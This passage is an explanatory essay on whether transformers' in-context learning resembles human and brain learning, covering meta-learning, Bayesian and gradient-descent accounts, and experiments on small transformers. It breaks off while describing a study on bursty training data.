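# Whether transformers learn, generalise and compute in the ways people and brains do

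## What is being compared, and what would count as resemblance

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, using an operation called attention, which lets each position draw information from other positions. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are transformers. After training, such a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, much as a person can, and its internal activity partly predicts the brain activity that scanners record in people reading or hearing the same text. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree a good deal about how far the likeness goes.

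Three questions are in dispute. When a transformer picks up a task from examples, is it using a learned ability to learn (meta-learning), or doing something narrower, such as recognising a task that training already covered? How far does its reasoning carry over to problems unlike those in its training? And when activity inside a model resembles activity in a brain, do the two work alike, or does the resemblance arise only because both were processing the same words? Forecasts of how models will behave on unfamiliar problems depend on the first two questions, since a system with a general procedure for learning should cope where a system that matches familiar patterns fails. The third determines how much neuroscientists can learn about the brain by studying transformers, in which they can read out and alter every part, as they cannot in a brain.

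### Next-word training and attention

A language model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. In training, it receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, this way on 300 billion tokens. In-weights learning means storing information, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, by changing the weights.

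The transformer design is older than GPT-3. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which successive layers revise. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks handle new combinations of known parts, describes the query as a request for the information needed at that position, the key as a description of the information a position offers, and the value as the content transferred if query and key match.

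Take the sentence "Mary dropped the cup and it broke". At "it", a head might produce a query that matches the key at "cup" well, the key at "Mary" less well and the key at "dropped" hardly at all. If the match scores were 3, 1 and 0, and if no other words competed, the head would draw about 84% of its result from the value at "cup", 11% from "Mary" and 4% from "dropped". The vector at "it" then carries information about a cup, which makes "broke" easier to predict. For all positions at once the calculation is

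$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $QK^T$ holds the dot product of every query with every key (a number that is large when two vectors point the same way), $d$ is the length of those vectors, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. In a language model a mask blocks every later position, so that a prediction can depend only on words that have already appeared.

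GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each head matches on, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what any given head does.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

In-context learning means improving at a task from examples in the input, with the weights fixed. Suppose someone types this:

```
tin cup -> cup cup tin
old dog -> dog dog old
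wet road -> road road wet
green hat ->
```

A capable model continues with "hat hat green". The rule (noun twice, then the adjective) is made up, so the model has to get it from the three finished lines. A sceptic can reply that copying and reordering words are both familiar operations and that only their combination is new. Either way, the examples changed the activity inside the network but none of its weights, so the rule is gone in a fresh prompt.

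For other prompts, "learning" is a more generous description. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) includes one that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves "goodbye" open. Nobody could work out "au revoir" from those two pairs, so the French must already be in the weights, and the examples only indicate which task to do. Something similar probably explains part of the early results for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy with an instruction alone and 71.2% with a batch of worked examples. Sample questions about other topics don't contain the missing facts, so the gain presumably came from showing what sort of answer to give. Lampinen and colleagues also note that some models stay accurate even when the answers in the examples are random.

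Brown and colleagues deliberately kept the term "in-context learning" neutral, so that it covers both learning a task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training.

### Meta-learning: an outer loop and an inner loop

Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, start from a textbook definition on which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. In-context learning easily meets this definition. To meta-learn, a system must also learn, over many tasks, a procedure that then learns each new task quickly, so that a slow outer loop produces a fast inner loop. An everyday example is a person who has learned a dozen card games and picks up the next one in five minutes.

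In their worked example, a biologist has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the average lengths of species cluster around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior knowledge with data, then gives a best guess of about 13.8 cm, a little below the sample average of 14.3 cm because most species are smaller.

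A programmer could simply write this formula into a computer. Meta-learning reaches it by another route. One generates a great many imaginary species, feeds their lengths to a network one at a time, and adjusts the weights $\Theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\Theta)\right]$$

which is the average log-probability that the network assigns to the next length given the ones so far. No prediction rule can beat Bayes' rule on this measure, so training pushes the network towards it. Afterwards $\Theta$ stays fixed. Three lengths from a new species go in, and a prediction close to the Bayesian one comes out. Binz and colleagues show a close match for the insect case, though they know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the ideal solution in general.

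The inner procedure need not resemble the outer one. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, the outer loop shapes the weights into a learning algorithm that can have quite different properties from its own and keeps working when the weights are frozen. The two procedures may also be alike, since attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent on simple regression problems. No child learns by gradient descent over billions of words, but that leaves open whether the fast procedure such training produces works like a person's.

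If words replace insect lengths and documents replace species, the quantity above becomes the training objective of a language model. Text often has the right structure for meta-learning, although nobody designed next-word training for that purpose. As Brown and colleagues pointed out, a single document may contain the same small task several times. Whatever helps a network pick up the task by the second or third instance lowers its error on the rest. The two-loop description has become common, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses it to introduce in-context learning.

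Lampinen and colleagues take the argument further. They argue that any set of sequences in which earlier context helps predict what comes later amounts to a meta-learning setting and will produce some kind of in-context learning. Their simplest example is a memory task, in which a network trained to repeat a vector after a delay can also repeat vectors that were not in its training data. Interpreting a pronoun is a more complex example. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to work out from this one sentence which object is bigger, then use that to interpret "it". They suggest that learning from explicit examples may develop from this kind of everyday language processing.

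The argument is persuasive, but it defines meta-learning very broadly. If repeating a vector counts, language-model training qualifies almost automatically, and the label tells us little about what the inner loop can do. The inner loop might only select among tasks already stored in the weights, or it might acquire tasks of a kind that training did not cover. Correct behaviour in the second case is out-of-distribution generalisation, and most of the substantive disagreement is about how much of it there is.

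### Four grades of resemblance

The claim that a model "does what people do" can mean that the model and people behave the same way, that their internal representations are the same (their activity encodes the same distinctions), that they follow the same algorithm, or that the same physical circuit carries out the computation. Each claim rules out more alternatives than the one before and needs more evidence.

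These claims can be ordered using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply to both minds and models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats representations and algorithms as separate objects of study within the algorithmic level, which gives four grades in total. Behaviour corresponds to the computational level, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explicitly equates the two, although Marr's computational level also covers why a system solves the problem it does.

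| What the two systems share | Marr's level | In a pair of calculators | Typical evidence from people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Computational | The same sums | Accuracy on the same tests |
| Representations | Algorithmic | Both store numbers as decimal digits | Similarity judgments, comparison of activity patterns |
| Algorithm | Algorithmic | Both add by columns and carry | Systematic errors, response times, changes made to intermediate steps |
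| Circuit | Implementation | The same parts with the same wiring | Recordings from single units, tracing connections, disabling parts |

Two calculators could get every sum right by different methods. One might add column by column from the right and carry, while the other starts at the first number and counts up by ones. Nobody could tell them apart from their answers alone, however many they checked.

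Timing can distinguish a machine that adds by counting up from the first number from one that adds digit by digit and carries. The counting machine takes far longer on 40 + 5,000 than on 40 + 7 or 5,000 + 40, whereas the carrying machine barely slows down for larger numbers, in either order. Damage also causes different errors in the two machines. A carrying machine that can no longer carry gives 52 for 27 + 35 but still gets 21 + 35 right, while a counting machine that occasionally skips a count is further off the larger the second number is. Their internal states differ too. Halfway through 27 + 35, the carrying machine holds a 2 and a carried 1, while the counting machine holds a running total such as 44. Changing the stored number and checking whether the answer shifts by the predicted amount is a better test than just observing it, because a stored number might play no part in the result.

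A brass-gear copy of the carrying machine would use the same algorithm as the electronic version but none of its circuitry. People who propose that silicon chips and neurons share "the same physical circuit" mean that parts with corresponding roles connect in corresponding ways, since the claim is false if taken literally.

Some of these methods work better than others on language models. Response time has no direct counterpart, because a standard transformer runs every token through the same layers no matter how hard the question is. The closest measure is the length of the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Errors are easier to compare. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. A person counting one by one would not find 29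 harder. GPT-4 probably did better on 30 because that number is more common in written text, which suggests that the errors come from its training to predict the next word.

Behaviour alone can sometimes distinguish two procedures, if the test includes unfamiliar cases. *From Frege to chatGPT* recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised 100 separate meanings. They agree on every sentence. But if both are taught a new name through a single sentence, only the speaker with the rule can understand it with the other nine predicates. Handling new combinations of known parts in this way is called compositional generalisation, and it explains why so much of the argument about language models concerns problems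 unlike their training data.

### Shared task or shared mechanism

When a model resembles a person or a brain, there are two competing explanations. The shared-task explanation is that they look alike because they receive the same inputs or solve the same problem. The shared-mechanism explanation makthe stronger claim that both reach the result by the same steps, carried out by corresponding parts. The two calculators share only a task. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a critique of treating language models as models of human cognition, cites an example from Rosa Cao of Stanford in which two students pass the same exam but one of them cheated. Philosophers call the general possibility that quite different systems can perform the same function multiple realizability.

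Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct a line of reasoning they think is common in neuroscience: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do; this model correlates; therefore it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but hardly anyone would defend the first premise if asked. That premise also implies that a model that doesn't do what humans do can't correlate with human data, and researchers don't accept this either. When an image classifier labels a subtly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, they adjust the classifier and carry on, without denying that it ever correlated with human judgments. For Guest and Martin, a good fit to the data is necessary but far from sufficient to show that a model does what humans do. This includes a good brain score, a number that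 expresses how well a model's activity predicts or resembles a brain's.

Looking inside either system can still be useful, because physical details can be evidence about function even where the function doesn't depend on them. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare the scientist to someone who has to infer the rules of chess by watching. A piece's shape doesn't make it a pawn, since people can play chess with coconuts in the sand. Yet an observer who sees eight identical pieces in the front row has a good clue that they all move alike.

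Both positions seem right, and together they set a fairly demanding standard. A resemblance that the shared task would produce anyway is no evidence for a shared mechanism. The evidence is stronger when models and people make the same errors, or when disabling a part has the same effect in both, but even shared errors need careful interpretation. Ku and colleagues report that language models, like people, more readily judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. That could reflect a common way of reasoning, or it could come from training on text by people who reason like that.

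## Mathematical results: how a transformer can learn without changing its weights

Theorists have two main explanations of how a network with fixed weights can learn from its input. On the Bayesian account, training on many tasks pushes a network's predictions towards those of Bayes' rule. On the gradient-descent account, the layers of a transformer run a known learning algorithm, gradient descent, on the examples in the prompt. The first describes what the network computes (Marr's computational level) and the second describes how it does so (his algorithmic level), so both could be true of the same network.

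### Why training favours Bayesian predictions

The network that predicted insect lengths came close to the Bayesian answer. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this should happen more generally. In place of species they have sources $\theta$, such as coins with different biases, which a program picks with probability $P(\theta)$. The network receives observations from a source but never $\theta$ itself. Its penalty at each step is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next: 0 if it was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave 1%. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is

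$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. Here $x_{<t}$ stands for everything observed so far. $P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$ is the probability of the next observation if $\theta$ is the true source, and $P(\theta\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that it is the true source, given the observations. The prediction is therefore an average over all the sources, in which the data determine how much each source counts.

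Suppose half of all coins are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time. For the first toss of an unknown coin, the formula gives heads a probability of 70%. After three heads in a row, the probability that the coin is fair falls from 50% to about 15%, so the prediction for the fourth toss is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.9, or about 84%. A network with fixed weights can implement the formula because only the data changes between tosses.

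*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains why no other predictor does better than the Bayesian one. The average extra log loss of any rival equals its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of sequences. This measure of the difference between two distributions is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. A trained network can reach the minimum loss only if some setting of its weights produces the Bayesian predictions and training finds that setting. The paper calls it "far from clear" that real networks meet these conditions. If they do, their predictions are nearly indistinguishable from those of an explicit Bayesian predictor, according to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025).

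If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), counting the tosses so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses from such coins. Nobody had programmed the network to count, but they found that its memory states formed a grid that closely resembled a table of head and tail counts, with heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads leading to the same place. The training data also didn't need to include a coin with exactly the same bias as the one being predicted, since the biases form a continuous range.

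### Prompts as evidence about a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They treat each document as shaped by a hidden concept. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, typically moves from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that has inferred it is in a biography can predict the next words better. Given a prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On the Bayesian reading, the two finished lines have raised the probability of the name-to-nationality concept until it dominates the average.

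A prompt that strings examples together doesn't read like the training text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins obscure. Their proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random generators that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each), that the language model fits this text exactly, and that the prompt's concept was one of those in training.

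They also built an artificial corpus with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In one setting a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer one 85%, and a recurrent network 96%, so in-context learning on this corpus does not depend on attention. When the training text contained only one concept, extra examples in the prompt did not improve accuracy. The network also failed on prompts from five new concepts.

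Learning from examples in this case meant selecting from a short list. The coin network was less restricted because its training covered a whole range of coins. The Bayesian account allows for both kinds of learning, and experiments on small transformers confirm that which one a network ends up with depends on the variety of tasks in its training.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Bayes' rule specifies an answer without specifying a method. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Their test case is linear regression. The prompt contains $N$ pairs, each an input vector $x_i$ with an output $y_i$, and the outputs come from a weighted sum $w\cdot x_i$ whose weights $w$ the learner doesn't know. The squared error of a guess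 at $w$ is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

and one step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, changes the guess by

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

If the guess starts at zero, the term $w\cdot x_i$ vanishes and the new guess is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. To predict the output for a new input $x_q$, one takes the dot product of this guess with $x_q$:

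$$\hat y_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

An attention head with $x_q$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values computes exactly this sum if it omits the softmax that standard attention applies to the dot products. This variant is called linear attention. Its output is the prediction that a regression model would make after one step of training on the prompt. The regression weights $w$ are not among the network's own weights, and the layer does not need to compute them explicitly.

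Suppose a layer with $\eta/N=1$ receives two examples, (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → −1. The query (3,1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the example inputs, so the layer predicts 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. The true weights, (2, −1), give the same answer.

If the second example is instead (1,1) → 1, which fits the same true weights, the dot products become 3 and 4, and the prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, twice the correct answer. Each input in the earlier pair isolated one weight, but both inputs now include the first coordinate, so a plain sum over examples counts its effect twice.

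Another layer can reduce the error that remains. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer also subtracts the current guess for each example from its $y_i$. After the step above, the implied weights are (3,1), which give 3 and 4 for the two examples, whose actual outputs are 2 and 1. The next layer therefore takes a step to reduce errors of −1 and −3. With $\eta/N=1$, this second step overshoots and moves the prediction from 10 to −5. With $\eta/N=0.25$, the prediction is 2.5 after one step, 3.4 after two, 4.5 after ten and 4.8 after twenty.

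### What trained networks turn out to compute

The weights described so far were chosen by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained networks on random regression problems with ten input dimensions and ten examples each, generating new problems at every step so that none repeated. After training, a single layer of linear attention made the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the hand-built ones so closely that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer and gradient descent both got worse by the same amount, which suggests that they follow the same procedure. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step.

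Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant that first shrinks the inputs along directions that many of them share, which reduces the double counting in the example above. Networks with softmax fitted the gradient-descent description less well. The main experiments also merged each input and its output into one token, which does not happen in ordinary text. When the two arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network apparently used its first layer to copy each pair into one token and its second to take the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues connect this copying to induction heads, a mechanism found in language models.

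In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained standard transformers with softmax attention on similar problems and examined which textbook method each network's predictions most resembled.

| Network | Closest textbook method |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | One gradient step, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 layers | Ridge regression, which finds the best fit subject to a penalty on large weights |
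| 8 or more layers | Ordinary least squares, the exact best fit |
| Deep network, noisy examples | Ridge regression with the Bayesian penalty |

The last row connects the two accounts. When the outputs contain random noise, the Bayesian solution is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. This becomes least squares as the noise goes to zero. As the researchers varied the noise, the penalty that best described the network's predictions varied with it. A deep enough transformer therefore gave roughly the Bayesian answer, while a shallow one used a method that requires less computation.

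A transformer that gives the Bayesian answer could have computed it in more than one way. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer could reach the ridge solution by repeated gradient steps or by an exact formula that updates the solution one example at a time. To look for signs of either method, they trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from a transformer's activity. The probes recovered the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ at around layer 7 and the regression weights at around layer 12. Both methods need that sum before they can compute the weights, so the finding suggests a step-by-step calculation but doesn't show which method the transformer used. The probes also can't establish that the transformer uses the quantities they recover.

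### Learning what tasks have in common

All these results concern how well a network solves the problem in its prompt. In meta-learning, experience of earlier tasks also makes a new one easier. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, prove that a simplified transformer can learn in this way.

Each of their tasks consists of two round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The learner sees some labelled points and has to assign a new point to the right cloud. $\mu$ differs between tasks but always lies in the same subspace of $k$ dimensions. With $d=500$ and $k=30$, each point has 500 measurements, but only 30 combinations of them ever separate the clouds. $R$ is the distance from the origin to $\mu$, relative to the noise.

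Any learner that sees only the new task needs at least on the order of $d/R^4$ examples. After training on enough tasks, the transformer needs on the order of $k/R^4$, apart from logarithmic factors. Magen and Vardi call this almost optimal because even a learner that knows the subspace in advance can improve on $k/R^4$ by at most logarithmic factors. In their experiment, with the dimensions above and 20,000 training tasks, the transformer was nearly as accurate as a method given the true subspace and more accurate than two standard methods without it.

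The prediction rule is the gradient-step formula with one trained matrix $W$ in the middle:

$$\hat y_q=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big)^{T}W\,x_q$$

If $W$ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the old formula with $\eta=1$. Magen and Vardi's analysis indicates that training makes $W$ behave much like a projection onto the shared subspace, which removes the noise in the other 470 dimensions. The outer loop has stored what the tasks have in common, so the inner loop only has to estimate $\mu$.

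The proof covers linear attention with that single trained matrix, Gaussian clouds of the same shape, and signals that are neither too weak nor too strong. The new task may differ from the training tasks in signal strength, but its $\mu$ has to lie in the same subspace. If $W$ is close to a projection, it would discard any signal outside that subspace, and the transformer would do worse than a learner with no prior experience. This is meta-learning, but it is limited to one family of tasks.

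### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use an approach that doesn't depend on regression. In a transformer, each attention layer feeds into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. They show that running the attention layer and MLP on a prompt and a query gives exactly the same output as running them on the query alone with slightly different MLP weights.

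The algebra is short. Let $a$ be the output of attention for the query alone, $a'$ its output when the prompt is present, and $W$ the first matrix of the MLP. Then $Wa'=(W+\Delta W)\,a$ if

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

This change has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, which is about the simplest change a matrix can undergo.

Dherin and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may help explain why language models can pick up patterns that were not in their training data. The identity alone doesn't explain this, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random weights that learn nothing. $\Delta W$ also depends on the query, whereas training produces one set of weights for all queries. The identity does provide a way to measure the effect of a prompt in the same units as the effect of training. *A Simple Generalisation of the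 Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

### From possible weights to real language models

A proof by construction shows that some setting of the weights makes a transformer run an algorithm. It can't show that training finds that setting, let alone that next-word training on ordinary text does. Nor is it evidence for one algorithm over another, since Akyürek and colleagues constructed weights for two different regression procedures in the same architecture. They say their proofs show what a transformer can implement, "though not necessarily learn". Von Oswald and colleagues found that training can produce weights that match a construction, but they showed this only for small networks trained solely on regression problems.

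*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that a wide gap remains between the hand-built construction and real language models. Language models train on text, not on solved problems of the same kind they will later be tested on. The hand-built layer's weights fix the step size $\eta/N$, although the number of examples $N$ changes from prompt to prompt. In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, an open language model from Meta, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

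Shen and colleagues also point out that the order of examples in a batch doesn't affect gradient descent, which averages over them. Shuffling the examples in a prompt often does change a language model's answer, an effect they measured on LLaMa-7B with ten orderings of eight labelled news items. They also compared prompting the model with fine-tuning it on the same examples, and found that the two changed its output probabilities in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

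The earlier papers answer some of these points. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their construction isn't unique, because only certain products of the matrices have to match. The individual matrices can then be full of non-zero entries, which weakens the argument from counting zeros. The argument from order rules out gradient descent on the whole batch, but gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, and Akyürek and colleagues built their gradient step for a single example. Shen and colleagues did measure one-at-a-time updating, but they applied it to LLaMa's own weights, whereas the theory concerns a much smaller model that exists only in the network's activity. Their evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that prompting is a form of fine-tuning, but less against a gradient-like calculation somewhere inside the network, which von Oswald and colleagues expected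 to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

### A test that Bayesian learners must pass

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, put the Bayesian account to a direct test. They consider data whose order carries no information, such as the outcomes of patients in a clinical trial. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have finished, and a language model fills in the other 50 from the results so far. The prediction for a patient should be the same, on average, whether the model makes it immediately or after inventing results for other patients, since invented results contain no new information. In symbols, for every $n$ and $k$,

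$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th outcome. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property.

Under the Bayesian coin rule, simulating another toss from the current prediction leaves the prediction unchanged on average. After three heads in four tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. A fifth toss simulated with that probability comes up heads two times in three, which raises the prediction to 5/7, and tails one time in three, which lowers it to 4/7. The average of the two new predictions, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 2/3.

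Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data from simple, known sources, using Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held while the models generated short continuations. On longer ones, the predictions drifted even though the models had received no new data. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more examples in the way Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues regard these results as falsifying the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

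One reply is that order does matter in ordinary text. A perfect Bayesian predictor of documents would predict that the tenth item in a list will differ from the first, and it would fail this test unless it had become certain that the list was an exception. Even with the artificial corpus that Xie and colleagues designed around Bayesian inference, rearranging four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of that change may only reflect a small network's imperfect fit. The guarantee from Ortega and colleagues is also weakest for sequences longer than those in training, and few web pages contain long runs of independent coin tosses.

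These replies save the Bayesian account by weakening it. Any model that assigns probabilities to whole sequences follows Bayes' rule for some prior, however odd, so the claim that a language model is Bayesian rules out almost nothing. Falck and colleagues tested a more specific version, in which the model treats the order of examples as irrelevant and updates accordingly, and the models from 2023 failed the test. Supporters have continued to develop the account, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) formalises it for large language models, again as inference over hidden concepts. To make such an account informative, researchers have to fix the concepts and their prior probabilities in advance, then predict how a language model's answers will change as examples accumulate.

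## Small transformers trained from scratch: when in-context learning appears and where it stops

When a model is trained on web text, nobody can list the tasks in the training data, measure how common each one is, or be sure that a task that looks new is unlike all of them. Many researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on data they generate themselves. They know every task in the training data, so they can test the model on tasks they left out, and they can change one property of the data at a time. In simple cases they can also calculate the best possible answer and compare the model's answer with it.

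### Learning functions that were not in training

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions. For each prompt, a program drew 20 random numbers as the weights of a new function, then listed random inputs with their outputs. Training covered 32 million different functions over 500,000 steps. At least 20 examples are needed to work out all 20 weights of a function. On new functions, the network's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

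Memorising the training functions can't explain this accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2 on a new function. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions, and it did nearly as well as the original, although the best match would give an error of about 0.5.

The same method worked for other families of functions, with a separate network for each.

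| Family of functions | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, with only 3 of 20 inputs relevant | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Two-layer neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |
| Decision trees with four levels of yes/no questions | 100 | 0.12 | 0.31 (XGBoost, told only the sign of each input) |

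The transformer's advantage over XGBoost, a widely used general-purpose method, may come from its training, which consisted entirely of decision trees with the same depth and the same kind of question. The outer loop could have stored what these trees have in common, so the result is not clear evidence of a discovery.

The network trained on linear functions was also accurate on some prompts unlike those in training. When the example inputs all came from one region and the query from another, its error after 40 examples was 0.004. Tripling the size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58, although the functions were still linear and least squares would have made no error. The network had learned a procedure that works on new functions, but only for inputs of roughly the size seen in training.

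### How many tasks training needs

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks. They trained transformers only on noisy examples from a fixed list of linear functions with eight weights each, then tested them on functions outside the list.

They compared the networks with two ideal strategies, which both apply Bayes' rule but with different priors. The memorising strategy is to assume that the current task is on the list and work out which one it is. The generalising strategy is to assume that the task could be any function from the distribution that produced the list, which for this problem means ridge regression.

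Suppose the training list has only two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and a new coin gives 3 heads in 10 tosses. The memorising strategy assigns almost all the probability to the fair coin, so it predicts heads with a probability of 50%, and more tails can't lower that prediction. The generalising strategy treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the tosses, so it predicts (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%.

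With up to about 64 functions on the list, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new functions. The memorising strategy itself improves as the list grows, but the transformers moved towards ridge regression at much shorter list lengths. The effect of extra training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, more training on the same list made the network more like the memorising strategy and, for lists of 1,024 functions or more, moved it away from ridge regression. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression and made it better at new functions.

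It is surprising that networks generalise above the threshold, because the memorising strategy has the lowest achievable error on the listed functions. A network that generalises therefore does slightly worse in training than it could. Raventós and colleagues call such a network "non-Bayesian", meaning that it doesn't follow Bayes' rule with the training list as its prior.

Further training pushes the network in a different direction above the threshold than below it, but useful generalisation can occur with fewer tasks. Performance on new functions was already improving well below the threshold, and the network that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 functions did well.

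The threshold also depends on the set-up. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights per function doubled, from about 16,000 functions for 8 weights to about 65,000 for 32. This is slow compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible functions. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, also lowered it. Both findings fit the idea that networks generalise partly because memorising a long list is hard for them.

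### When the network could simply memorise

In those experiments the function changed from prompt to prompt, so a network had to use the examples. But in ordinary text, most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, and a network can store those meanings in its weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated why in-context learning would develop at all under such conditions.

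The researchers used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consisted of eight drawings with their labels, followed by a ninth drawing for the transformer to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In some sequences, which they call bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. Natural text is bursty too. For example, a surname that is rare overall may appear ten times in one article.

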